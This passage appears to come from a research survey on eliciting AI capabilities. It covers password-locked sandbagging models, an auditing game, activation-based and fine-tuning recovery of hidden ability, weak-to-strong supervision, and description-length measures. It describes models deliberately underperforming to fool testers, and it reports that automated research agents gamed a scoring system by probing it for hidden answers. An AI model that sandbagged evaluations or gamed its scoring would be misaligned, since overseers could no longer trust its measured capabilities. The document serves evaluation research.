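In all these experiments the researchers knew the model was locked, which real evaluators would not know. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by AISI, therefore used two teams. The red team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability on at least one task. The blue team had to find the underperforming models without knowing how many there were or how they had been trained. It had one small trusted model, Llama 3.1 8B, for comparison.

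A model counted as a sandbagger if it scored at least 10 percentage points higher with its password than without it on at least one task. The five tasks covered reasoning, programming, graduate-level science, noughts and crosses, and hacking exercises in which the model must find hidden text on a computer system. The red team also gave strange but harmless habits to three of the models, two of which were honest, to mislead the blue team.

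The blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations. It then had up to 80 more hours, in which it could also train the models. After each phase, it estimated how likely each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | honest, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
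| Maple | honest, sometimes switched language | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | sandbagged only on the hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | honest, but small | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase the blue team judged only Oak correctly. It suspected all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In the second phase it got Cedar and Maple right but changed its mind about Oak, so it finished with two out of five. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average. The team may have exaggerated its confidence, because to win it had to report at least 90% confidence that a sandbagger was sandbagging.

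Yew was a copy of the small trusted model, padded with layers that only made it look larger. The blue team expected more from a model of that size and mistook its ordinary failures for deliberate ones. An automated reviewer made a similar mistake with Baobab, whose score of 49.9% on the science questions was so close to 50% that the reviewer saw it as a possible sign of deliberate calibration. Cedar, however, made the kind of mistakes a weaker model makes, and the team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts.

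### Training on the task compared with other methods

Prompting led to most of the blue team's wrong verdicts in the first phase. The team tried solved examples and sixteen other system prompts, some of them irrelevant, like Bible verses. Honest models often improved as much as sandbagging ones, and Cedar gained less than Yew. But prompting also raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by 8 points, which gave the team its one well-founded suspicion.

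In the second phase, the blue team took one transcript of a Claude model solving a task that was difficult for the tested model, trained the tested model on it repeatedly, and kept the version with the best score. On every task where the team tried this with Cedar, it scored higher than it did with the password. The team ran out of time to try the method on the hacking exercises. The researchers did so after the game, and Oak's score rose by about 35 points, compared with only 13 from its password. Some of these gains may be inflated, because the team chose the best version by its score on the same evaluation.

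Honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, so the blue team kept suspecting it. The largest gains were in noughts and crosses, where most models reached nearly 100% after one demonstration. The computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could succeed by repeating the demonstrated moves, which is closer to teaching than to elicitation.

Training on other tasks helped with Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, but did almost nothing for Oak. After training on one science question, Cedar gained 17 points on the hacking exercises and 41 in noughts and crosses. Training Oak on one example from the reasoning test raised its reasoning score by 7 points but did not change its hacking score. Demonstrations from a neighbouring task are therefore a poor substitute for demonstrations from the task itself if a model may be sandbagging on only one task.

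The blue team also tried anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to comply with harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but no model's performance improved, and performance on most tasks declined. A model that has stopped refusing may therefore still be underperforming, which matters because testers commonly use helpful-only models to get past refusals. Earlier studies had used this training successfully on locked models, often with examples much closer to the evaluation.

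After the game, the researchers also tested noise injection. For each task, they divided the best score under noise by the ordinary score. This ratio averaged 1.09 when a model was sandbagging and 1.04 when it was performing well. The difference was statistically significant, but it took many runs to detect and was too small and irregular to identify a sandbagger reliably. In models that had merely been told to underperform, noise roughly doubled the score.

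Taylor and colleagues concluded that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. This suits an absolute standard, because testers can train every model on the task and check whether it reaches a danger threshold without explaining why its score rose. Detecting sandbagging requires that explanation, and an honest model that had lacked a good example looks much like one that was holding back. The game involved one blue team and ten models, counting a practice round, so it gives no reliable error rate for detecting sandbagging or for deciding whether a model reaches a threshold.

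### Recovering ability through a model's activations

Fine-tuning needs demonstrations and access to the weights, and it can teach as well as reveal. Two groups have tried to reach the hidden ability more directly. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, revisited the finding that steering fails. Their method has four steps:

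1. Run the model on about 40 questions, once while it answers honestly and once while it underperforms, and record the activations at each layer.
2. Subtract the average underperforming activations from the average honest ones. The difference gives a direction v, scaled to length 1.
3. Record t, the position of the honest activations along that direction.
4. On new questions, move the activations h to that position at a few selected layers and leave everything else unchanged:

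h′ = h − (h·v)v + tv.

Subtracting (h·v)v removes the activation's current position along v, and adding tv replaces it with the honest position. Ordinary steering would add a multiple of v without first removing the current position.

In one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, activations along v were at −28 in the locked state and +68 in the unlocked state. As the researchers moved the position from the first value to the second, the score stayed low, rose steeply about 61% of the way across (at roughly +31), and then levelled off. Setting the position to zero covers only 29% of the distance and recovered just 26% of the score gap, while moving it all the way to the unlocked value recovered nearly all of it. A method that pushes in the right direction can therefore fail because it stops too early.

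Le and colleagues tested eleven locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice science questions and recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap, about as much as fine-tuning did. Moving the activations in a random direction recovered nothing, and noise injection failed on all eleven models. The method also worked on a model that scored 85% normally but about 4% when its prompt suggested a test. On programming tasks, it worked on models specialised for code but was fragile on a general one.

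The researchers then applied the same procedure to the models released with *The Elicitation Game*. They recovered 99% and 94% of the gap on two Mistral models, but only 44% on Gemma-2-9B. The method failed against the harder lock, and the models did not return to coherent answers.

The main practical obstacle is that the first step requires an honest reference, meaning examples of the same model doing its best. Le and colleagues got these from the password-locked models by supplying the password. Niyigaba and colleagues point out that an evaluator who knows the password does not need elicitation. In some cases, an honest instruction or a few honest examples can serve as the reference instead. But a direction found for one way of inducing underperformance did not work for another, so testers would need examples that match the kind of sandbagging they face, and they may not know which kind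 that is.

Niyigaba and colleagues used a method that does not need the password. They compared which attention heads varied together when a model was honest and when it was sandbagging, and selected the heads whose links to related heads weakened most. When Mistral-24B was instructed to underperform, switching those heads off raised its MMLU score from about 24% to 53%, and training them raised it to 71%. For the password-locked models, they used prefill to obtain the honest examples, so a real evaluator could use the method, but only where prefill already brings out some of the ability. On the ordinarily locked base model, prefill alone scored 57%, higher than the 52% they got by training the heads.

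### What each method recovered

The table gives the share of the gap between the locked score and the password score. Where the published result is a chart or a verdict instead of a number, the entry is in words.

| Method | Experiment | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good demonstrations | Greenblatt and colleagues: programming, mathematics, multiple choice | close to 100% |
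| Fine-tuning on good demonstrations | Greenblatt and colleagues: critiques | well below 100% |
| Fine-tuning on Llama 7B's answers | Greenblatt and colleagues | partial, often far below 100% |
| Reinforcement learning | Greenblatt and colleagues: programming, critiques | most |
| Fine-tuning on one demonstration of the task | Taylor and colleagues: Cedar | over 100% |
| Fine-tuning on one demonstration of the task | Taylor and colleagues: Oak, hacking | about 270% |
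| Fine-tuning on other tasks | Taylor and colleagues: Oak, hacking | about 0% |
| Anti-refusal training | Taylor and colleagues: Cedar and Oak | none |
| Prompting | Taylor and colleagues: Oak, hacking | about 60% |
| Prompting | *The Elicitation Game*: multiple choice, both locks | the real ability |
| Activation steering | *The Elicitation Game*: multiple choice | failed |
| Setting activations to an honest value | Le and colleagues: eleven models, multiple choice | 94–101% |
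| Setting activations to an honest value | Le and colleagues: models from *The Elicitation Game*, ordinary lock | 99%, 94% and 44% |
| Setting activations to an honest value | Le and colleagues: harder lock | failed |
| Noise injection | Le and colleagues: eleven models | failed |

The two numbers for Oak are gains of 35 and 8 points divided by the 13-point gain from the password. They are rough because there were only 78 hacking exercises, so 13 points is about ten exercises.

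### Are artificial locks easier or harder to undo than natural failures?

These fractions would be most useful if they also applied to models that nobody has locked. A method that recovers 95% from locked models might then count as reaching 95% of the maximum elsewhere. But an artificial lock may be unusually easy to undo. It can amount to a simple rule about when to perform well, which is consistent with the sharp jump that Le and colleagues measured in Qwen. An ordinary model's failure may depend on its context in much more complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues had also recently trained most of their models to do the tasks well, which may have made that behaviour easier to bring back than an ability the model rarely uses. In a small experiment with toy models, they found that models locked from the beginning of their training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock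 as models locked afterwards, though the number was still small and all the models eventually unlocked.

Locks can also be harder to undo than natural failures. The red team in the auditing game was trying to defeat the blue team, while many ordinary failures have an innocent cause, such as a badly worded question, and disappear once someone rewrites the prompt. A model that decided on its own to underperform might have to reason about when and how to do it, and testers who can read that reasoning might catch it. The locked models didn't need to reason this way, so Taylor and colleagues expect current models to be easier to catch than theirs, though they don't guarantee it.

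How researchers build a locked model thus affects the result. Interpretability methods try to read a model's behaviour from its internals, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that their success on specially trained models also depends strongly on how those models were trained. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) argues that a lock that a few prompts can break provides little evidence about more capable models. One hardened model in the paper resisted unlocking better than earlier models did.

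None of the locked models in the auditing game adapted their behavior to the tester. A model that understood its situation might perform well whenever it seemed to be in training and underperform at other times, in which case training would leave it unchanged. It might also avoid producing good answers at all, which would leave reinforcement learning nothing to reward. Taylor and colleagues regard both as open problems. Experiments on an instruction-following model with a password provide at best indirect evidence about them.

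### The password score is not the maximum

Even if locks imitated natural failures perfectly, the known ceiling would still be only the ability that somebody locked, and the model's maximum could be higher. Training on one demonstration added about 35 points to Oak's locked score, so its maximum after training is at least 35 points above that score. The password added 13 points, which is at most 13/35, or 37%, of the distance from the locked score to the maximum. A method that recovered 100% of Oak's locked ability would therefore have missed most of the available improvement.

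The other 22 points may have been in the model before fine-tuning or may have come from the demonstration. The difference matters little to someone asking what a user with access to the weights could achieve. Greenblatt and colleagues say that their models test only for abilities that a prompt could reach, and that tools or further training may add others. METR's scaffolds and the harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 added such abilities, which a perfect result on a locked model would not have predicted.

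The range of results also makes it hard to choose a guaranteed fraction f. Take a multiple-choice test with a floor of 25% and a danger threshold of 50%. A tester who relied on the lowest of Le and colleagues' eleven results would set f at 0.94, and could rule out the threshold if the model scored below

25 + 0.94 × (50 − 25) = 48.5%.

With the 44% from Gemma, the cut-off falls to 36%. A model scoring 45% would be safe by the first calculation and undecided by the second. The tester could not have predicted Gemma's result from the eleven models, and the next model's result could be worse. Both calculations also treat the password score as the maximum. Le and colleagues adopt the view that editing a model's weights or activations gives "upper-bound estimates" of its ability, but an edit that recovers less than half of a known gap cannot by itself establish an upper bound.

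Locked models are more useful for rejecting a procedure than for certifying one. If anti-refusal training recovers nothing from a model known to be underperforming, testers who planned to rely on it need another method. METR's suggestion of running a whole evaluation on a password-locked model is a test of this kind. If the evaluation recovers the hidden ability, that result can serve as one premise in a wider argument that a low score is an upper bound. The premise covers only models and methods like those in the trial, and it is weakest for a model that outperforms its testers. The procedures with the best results needed a good demonstration or an honest reference, and on tasks that no person can do well, the only demonstrations available may come from people or models weaker than the one under test.

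## Drawing out a strong model's ability with weak supervision

When a model outperforms every available person, testers may have only answers worse than its own to train it on. In December 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in which they trained strong models on the answers of much weaker ones. The weak model stood for human supervisors, and the strong model for a system that outperforms them. The researchers measured how much of the gap this training closed between the weak model's score and the score the strong model reached when trained on correct answers. They wanted to make future models safe and useful, not to test them for dangerous abilities.

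### From weak labels to a recovered fraction

Each experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct answers, then have it label a fresh set of examples. Its own accuracy is the floor F.
2. Fine-tune a large model, the "student", on those labels. Its accuracy is E.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling C.

The student could learn to copy its supervisor, including the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues hoped that a strong model would already have learned to do the task in its original training, so that flawed labels would be enough to show it which task to do.

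They report most of their results as charts, but a smaller experiment with images has exact numbers. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled pictures for a stronger model from the DINO family, which had learned from images without any labels. AlexNet classified 56.6% of the test pictures correctly. The DINO model trained on AlexNet's labels reached 64.2%, a gain of 7.6 points. Trained on correct labels it reached 74.9%, which is 18.3 points above AlexNet. The performance gap recovered is therefore

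(64.2 − 56.6)/(74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6/18.3 ≈ 41.5%.

A second DINO model recovered more of its gap (58%) but reached only 60.7% accuracy, because its ceiling was 63.7%. If a task required 62% accuracy, only the model with the lower recovered fraction would be good enough.

The first model's 64.2% is 86% of the ceiling. The performance gap recovered, however, measures only the student's improvement over its supervisor, so the same student score would give a different fraction if the supervisor had been better or worse.

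### Results on language, chess and human preferences

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family that differed in training computation by a factor of up to ten million. For the language tasks, the researchers turned 22 datasets into yes-or-no questions. In chess, the model had to find the best first move in a puzzle. In reward modelling, it had to predict which of several ChatGPT replies a person would prefer.

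| Task | Gap recovered with plain fine-tuning | With further methods |
|---|---|---|
| Language | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student, up from about 25% |
| Chess | close to 0 with the smallest supervisors, over 40% in some cases where student and supervisor were close in size | higher, especially for larger students |
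| Reward modelling | usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | about 10–20 points higher |

The improvement on language tasks came from rewarding the student for trusting its own confident answers. Let w be the probability of "true" according to the weak supervisor, and s the student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1. The student then trains towards

(1 − α)w + αs,

where α rises to 0.75 for the largest students. If the supervisor puts the probability at 30% and the student's answer is "true", the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training now reinforces an answer that contradicts the label. This helps only if the student tends to be right when the two disagree. On some datasets it made little difference or did harm, and it slightly hurt smaller students.

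For chess, the researchers moved up in stages, with the weakest model labelling puzzles for a somewhat stronger one, which then labelled puzzles for the next. With plain fine-tuning on chess, however, some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without any fine-tuning, so training intended to draw out an ability had suppressed part of it. The recovered fraction could still be positive in these cases because it compares the student with its supervisor, not with its own score before fine-tuning.

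OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), claimed that a GPT-2-level supervisor could "elicit most of GPT‑4's capabilities", close to the level of GPT-3.5. "Most" is a relative claim, while "close to the level of GPT-3.5" is an absolute one. Both describe results on the language tasks with the best method. The reward-modelling results do not support "most".

The fraction also depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's verdict to every question ("I think this is correct. What do you think?"), which made it trivial to copy. The average gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% with plain fine-tuning, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence method. When the supervisor's mistakes were random, the student could do much better than its labels. Burns and colleagues expect future models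 to be good at predicting human mistakes, so their results may be too optimistic. Their models had also probably seen human answers to similar questions during pretraining, which makes an ability easier to bring out. The image experiment avoids the second problem, since the DINO models had never seen labels.

Longer training can make a strong model copy its weak supervisor more closely. In reward modelling with a large gap between supervisor and student, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had finished one pass through the data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical paper, traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective, and advises against training the strong model too long on weak labels.

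### The ceiling is another test result

Burns and colleagues say the ceiling intuitively corresponds to "everything the strong model knows". In practice, it is the score from one training procedure with one set of correct answers, and a better procedure can raise it. For reward modelling, they added a round of training on the text of the conversations, without the human preferences. This improved the students but also improved models trained on the correct preferences, so they had to recalculate the ceiling.

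Another of their comparisons shows how much the choice of ceiling matters. On a selection of the language tasks, a simple classifier that took the strong model's internal activations as input averaged 72% when trained on correct answers, while fine-tuning the whole model on correct answers averaged 82%. If a supervisor scored 60% and an elicitation method reached 72%, the method would recover 100% of the gap with the classifier as the ceiling, but only 55% (12/22) with the fine-tuned model as the ceiling.

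A method can also recover more than 100% by beating the model trained on correct answers. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) may contain an example. Using preference data from four online forums, it compares models trained on a small model's labels with what appear to be models trained on human labels. An automated judge gave the models trained on the small model's labels an average score of 56.6 and the others 53.9. If 53.9 is the ceiling, the recovered fraction exceeds 100% for any supervisor that scored below it. People's preferences are inconsistent and sometimes mistaken, so training on them may produce a low ceiling, and exceeding it would not mean that the models had exceeded their maximum.

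When nobody knows the correct answers to a task, researchers cannot measure the ceiling or calculate the fraction. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this will happen with tasks that superhuman models solve and people cannot evaluate. Their experiments therefore measure the fraction a method recovers only on tasks with known answers. Applying that fraction to a task without known answers requires the same kind of inference as applying results from locked models to ordinary ones.

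### Training a model on its own labels

By 2025 researchers were getting strong results without any outside supervisor. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label its own training data. Their algorithm looks for a set of labels D that fit together, by trying to maximise

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D).

P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both being "true". Without the second term, the algorithm could get a high score by giving every example the same label. The constant α sets the balance between the two. The search works as follows:

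1. Give a few examples (about eight) random labels.
2. Choose another example and give it the label the model considers most likely in view of the rest.
3. Resolve any contradictions this creates, changing earlier labels if necessary.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls, keep it only with some probability, which shrinks as the search continues.

The researchers repeat steps 2 to 4 and then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels. The fine-tuned model matched one trained on correct labels at judging mathematical solutions and the truth of common claims, which amounts to recovering about 100% of the gap. It beat one trained on crowdsourced human labels at judging which reply was more helpful and harmless. On the truthfulness test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell moderately short of the ceiling, and a 70-billion-parameter one reached it. The researchers at first thought the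 results were too good to be true, so they repeated the experiment after deleting the correct labels from the files, and one of them independently replicated it with a different model and code.

They also tested the method on deciding which of two blog posts a man had written, a task models do much better than people. Human annotators were right 60% of the time. The unsupervised method reached 80%, the same as training on correct labels. They could measure this ceiling even though people were poor judges, because the bloggers had stated their gender. Some tests of dangerous abilities also have answers that are easy to check, such as the hacking exercises in the auditing game. For many others, including advice on a long scientific project, nobody has a list of correct answers.

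The method did no better than guessing on a task that Wen, Ankner and colleagues designed to defeat it. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to choose the better poem. The method failed because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem favored poems that mention the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which such methods succeed when the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that produced the data. A low score after unsupervised elicitation may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that it did not identify which ability the testers wanted.

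In a larger trial, the researchers trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average it did about as well as a version trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. The trial compared these two training methods with each other and not with a ceiling, so both may have left some of the model's ability unused.

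### AI agents take over the research

In 2026 Anthropic gave the problem to its own models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first had two people spend seven days tuning four earlier methods. The weak supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the strong student was a Qwen model with 4 billion, and the task was to predict which chat reply people preferred. The best method recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. They recovered 97% of the gap in five days, with 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

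One of their more successful methods, which recovered 78%, uses the supervisor's confidence, the student's preference and how stable that preference is when the prompt changes to estimate when the supervisor is likely to be wrong. Where the supervisor seems unreliable, the method gives more weight to the student's preference. It then trains the student on the corrected labels, re-estimates the supervisor's errors and repeats the process.

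The results depended heavily on the task. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method recovered 94% on mathematics but only 47% on coding. Their second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but made coding performance worse, so its fraction there was negative. The 97% recovered on the chat task therefore did not guarantee a similar fraction on coding.

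Some of the agents' solutions had nothing to do with elicitation. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and told the student to choose it. On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents also extracted hidden answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and resubmitting. If the recovered fraction rose, the new answer was correct. Anthropic disqualified the hacks it detected. But the agents could submit as often as they liked, so even honest attempts could overfit to the test questions, and the researchers recommend checking any new method on entirely different datasets.

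Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried the 78% method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems. It raised the score by 0.5 points, within the range of random variation. They suspect they did not elicit the model's preferences properly, because they only asked it to choose between the letters A and B, without letting it reason first.

The size of the agents' advantage over people is also uncertain, since the comparison was with only two researchers working for a week. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a later study of AI agents working on ten alignment problems, used 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, but still cautions that researchers at leading companies might have more time, resources and incentive to find stronger ideas.

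Anthropic's summary describes a score of 1 as the best performance the strong model "could possibly deliver". The technical report defines it more narrowly as matching the student trained on correct answers, which is all the experiment measured. The 97% therefore doesn't show that only 3% of the available improvement remained.

### Carlsmith's two definitions for useful work

Eliciting well below 100% of a model's maximum ability may be enough for someone who wants to put it to work. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers how much people would need to elicit from a superintelligent AI (one vastly better than humans at almost every cognitive task). He too separates what a system can do from what people can get it to do.

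Carlsmith considers a strict definition on which people have solved the alignment problem only if they can elicit any kind of task performance the system is capable of. He grants that this may fit common usage better, but sets it aside as "a higher standard than we need". His own definition requires that people avoid an AI takeover, gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and can elicit "some significant portion" of those benefits from the superintelligent agents they have built. In a revised version of the argument, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, he asks for the systems' "main beneficial capabilities" and defines elicitation as the performance one gets when an AI tries its best to do the task in the desired way.

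Carlsmith gives several reasons for the lower standard. People elicit ability to obtain benefits such as cures for diseases, and they can accept a somewhat slower or more expensive system if they still get most of those benefits. They may also get some benefits from other sources, such as narrower AI systems or large numbers of agents only slightly better than humans. Extra intelligence may add little where something else limits progress, such as the time a medical experiment takes. Once people have safe help from a superintelligent system, they can use it to work on whatever they have not yet achieved, including the safety of the next system.

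Carlsmith's standard is closer to an absolute one, because he cares whether people can get enough from a model for their purposes. His phrase "some significant portion" sounds relative, but he never sets a percentage. If a model's elicited performance is good enough to help cure a disease, its users don't need to know how much better it could have been.

### Why a significant portion is not enough when testing for danger

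Carlsmith applies the lower standard to benefits and treats safety as a separate requirement. He does not claim that the standard would work for measuring danger, and most of his reasons for it don't apply to that use. Users who elicit 80% of a model's ability to do medical research lose the benefit of the other 20%, but if testers elicit 80% of its ability to attack computer networks, an attacker may still find the rest. Even 95% of the maximum, which is surely a significant portion, was not enough for the testers of Model A in the earlier example.

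Access to other systems helps people who want useful work from AI, because a second system can supply what the first does not. It also helps attackers, who can combine several models, so testers have more to account for. Later improvements can make up for poor elicitation if the goal is useful work, but they can also push a model that is already public over a danger threshold.

Another difference is that a test for danger exists to establish whether the model is safe. In the notes, Carlsmith points out that a system can be safe and useful without anyone verifying it, although he considers verification important. A test for danger fails if the model is below the threshold but the testers cannot show it.

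The argument about bottlenecks partly carries over. Suppose a project requires 90 days of laboratory work and 10 days of thinking. A model that makes the thinking ten times faster reduces the total from 100 days to 91, and one that makes it a hundred times faster reduces it to 90.1. The difference between those two models matters as little for a biological weapon as for a medicine, so testers can tolerate a large elicitation gap in the speed of thinking, unless better thinking would also shorten the laboratory work or make success more likely. Software attacks have fewer physical steps to slow them down.

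The strict definition would still require too much of a test for danger. Testers who want to know whether a model can help build a weapon need to rule out performance above a certain level on that task. They don't need the model's best performance on unrelated tasks, or even its best chemistry once it has clearly passed the threshold. Weak-to-strong experiments instead measure the average share of a performance gap that a method recovers on questions with known answers. Burns and colleagues also assume that pretrained models are not deceiving their trainers, and testers looking for sandbagging can't rely on that assumption.

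## Telling elicitation from teaching in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning has produced many of the best elicitation results so far, but it can also teach a model new capabilities. With enough examples and computation, developers can train a large language model to do almost anything a model of its design can learn, regardless of what it could do before. If the stated conditions for a model's maximum allow unlimited fine-tuning, the maximum no longer describes the model under test. A carefully trained model and a model of the same design with random weights would have the same maximum, because further training could in principle give both the same weights.

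This is a problem for a relative standard. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of tasks after elicitation. If 100 training examples could raise the score to 50%, and a million could raise it to 95%, the elicitation reached either 80% or 42% of the maximum, depending on how many examples one allows. Testers could count only the improvements that bring out an existing ability, but then they would need a way to tell these from improvements that add a new ability.

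### Two earlier definitions of having a capability

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper introducing its programming model Codex, defines capability in an appendix. A model is capable of a task if it has the capacity to do it, even a latent one. A model qualifies if people can get it to do the task by prompting it, by fine-tuning it on much less data than its pretraining used, by editing its internals, or by another technique that uses latent abilities without adding new ones. It also qualifies if it can do a second task that requires the first. For example, a model that multiplies long numbers by working through every step must be able to add.

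The researchers needed this definition to show that Codex sometimes writes worse code than it could. They put three solved problems before each new one. When the solutions contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than when they were correct, and the gap grew with model size. An instruction to write correct code helped only a little. The better results with correct solutions showed what Codex was capable of. To call the model misaligned, the researchers also had to show that it could tell when a user wanted correct code. They did not test this, but assumed that someone could easily fine-tune Codex to recognise the instruction.

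The phrase "much less data" leaves the borderline unclear, because even a small share of the pretraining data is a lot of text. For a model pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, a thousandth is 10 billion, or roughly 100,000 novels, which is enough to teach many new skills. The limit also rises with the amount of pretraining data, so the same fine-tuning could count as teaching for one model and elicitation for a model pretrained on more data. The condition about latent abilities would exclude such cases, but it assumes the distinction that testers are trying to draw. The definition has "various problems and subtleties", according to its own footnote.

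Philosophers start from a different idea, which goes back at least to G. E. Moore, that people can do whatever they would do if they tried. Some philosophers have adapted this to language models, which may not try to do anything in the ordinary sense. In their version, a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions (a prompt, a scaffold, a way of sampling its output), it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as aimed at that task.

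Evaluators can check whether a model worked out its answer by varying the question. Suppose a model answers "63" when asked for 46 + 17. If it is adding, changing 46 to 47 should change the answer, and replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. If it answers 63 only because the prompt told it to give that answer to every question, it fails the first check, and its correct answer is no evidence that it can add. Evaluators discard outputs that fail such checks and calculate the success rate on the rest. They should be careful with this rate if few outputs remain. A model that attempts only 20 of 1,000 questions and gets 19 right has a success rate of 95%, but that rate is based on only 2% of the questions.

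This analysis handles refusals well. Safety training makes a model attempt harmful tasks less often without making the attempts worse, so the model keeps the ability. A model is harder to classify if no prompt could get it to attempt the task. It might succeed if it tried, yet it seems odd to say that it can do the task.

Fine-tuning is another borderline case, because the analysis identifies a model by its architecture and weights, so changing the weights creates a different model. The new model's success is only indirect evidence about the original, but it is good evidence if the fine-tuning took very little computation compared with the original training. The philosophers set no limit on the computation allowed, but they suggest that the amount needed might measure how hard an ability is to elicit.

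### Counting the bits a model learns

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how much a model learned by counting bits of information. The amount of data or computation doesn't measure this, since a thousand copies of one example contain little more information than a single copy.

They begin with the cost of a prediction. If a model gives the correct answer a probability p, that answer costs −log₂ p bits. An answer with a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, an answer with a probability of 1/4 costs 2 bits, and an answer the model was certain of costs nothing. The calculation has four steps:

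1. Before the model trains on an example, record the cost of the correct answer.
2. Train the model on that example and go on to the next.
3. Add up the costs c₁ to cₙ of all n examples.
4. When training is over, measure the average cost L of the correct answers to new questions of the same kind, and subtract n times L from the total.

The result is the excess description length:

EDL = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) − nL.

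The remainder is the extra loss the model incurred because it had not yet finished training. Only the losses from the first pass through the examples count, even if training repeats them.

Donoway and colleagues also explain the formula by describing a message. Two people have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only one has the answers. She sends the answers one at a time, in a code that is shorter for answers to which the model assigns higher probability, and after each one both people train their copies on it. The sum in the formula is the length of the whole message. After this training, the answers to n new questions would need a message of length nL. The difference between the two lengths is the information that went into the models and now helps them predict.

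As an example, take two models that both begin by guessing on questions with four options, so that each answer costs 2 bits. Model C already has the skill and only has to find out what the test requires. Its answers cost 2, 1 and 0.5 bits on the first three examples and 0.25 bits from then on, which is also its average cost on new questions. Eight examples cost 4.75 bits, so its EDL is

4.75 − 8 × 0.25 = 2.75 bits.

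Model D has to learn the skill. Its cost falls by 0.00175 bits with every example and reaches 0.25 bits after 1,000 examples. These cost about 1,126 bits in total, so its EDL is

1,126 − 1,000 × 0.25 = 876 bits.

The two models started and finished at the same level, but D absorbed over 300 times as much information on the way.

More examples raise the EDL only if the model learns from them. If C trains on another 992 examples and each takes exactly as many bits to encode as a new question would after training, its EDL stays at 2.75 bits. Training on random answers gives an EDL near zero, because memorising them doesn't help with new questions.

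### Replacing the best possible result with the achieved one

An older measure, surplus description length, subtracts nL\* instead of nL, where L\* is the lowest average loss that any setting of the model's weights could achieve. L\* corresponds to the maximum M, and researchers usually don't know either one. Donoway and colleagues replace L\* with L because anyone who has trained a model can measure L.

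The replacement can make a large difference. If the best possible weights would reduce C's loss to 0.05 bits per example, its surplus description length would be 4.35 bits after eight examples and about 203 bits after 1,000, while its EDL is 2.75 bits in both cases. The two measures differ by n(L − L\*), which nobody can calculate without knowing L\*.

Donoway and colleagues prove that the difference between the measures per example shrinks to zero as data grow, provided that training approaches the best possible weights. The total difference may still grow. Testers also cannot confirm the condition on training for a real model, because they would need to know L\*.

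EDL therefore can't supply the missing denominator of a relative standard, because it can be small even when fine-tuning stops far short of the best result. Researchers made the same trade when they used the password score as a ceiling. Even knowing L\* would not solve the original problem, because L\* is the minimum over all possible weights and so is the same for a trained model and an untrained one of the same design.

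### How the two kinds of learning differ as data grow

Donoway and colleagues distinguish elicitation from teaching by how the EDL per example changes as the training set grows, and they don't propose a threshold in bits. With elicitation, the EDL per example should fall from the start because the first few examples supply nearly all the information. With teaching, it may rise first because a model trained on only some parts of a skill cannot yet generalise well. The table shows both patterns for models C and D, assuming that D's loss stays at 0.25 bits after 1,000 examples.

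| Training examples | Model C, bits per example | Model D, bits per example |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.028 | 0.088 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 0.088 |

A single measurement could mislead. After eight examples, C has absorbed more information than D because D has hardly begun to learn. D also has the same value at 100 examples as at 10,000.

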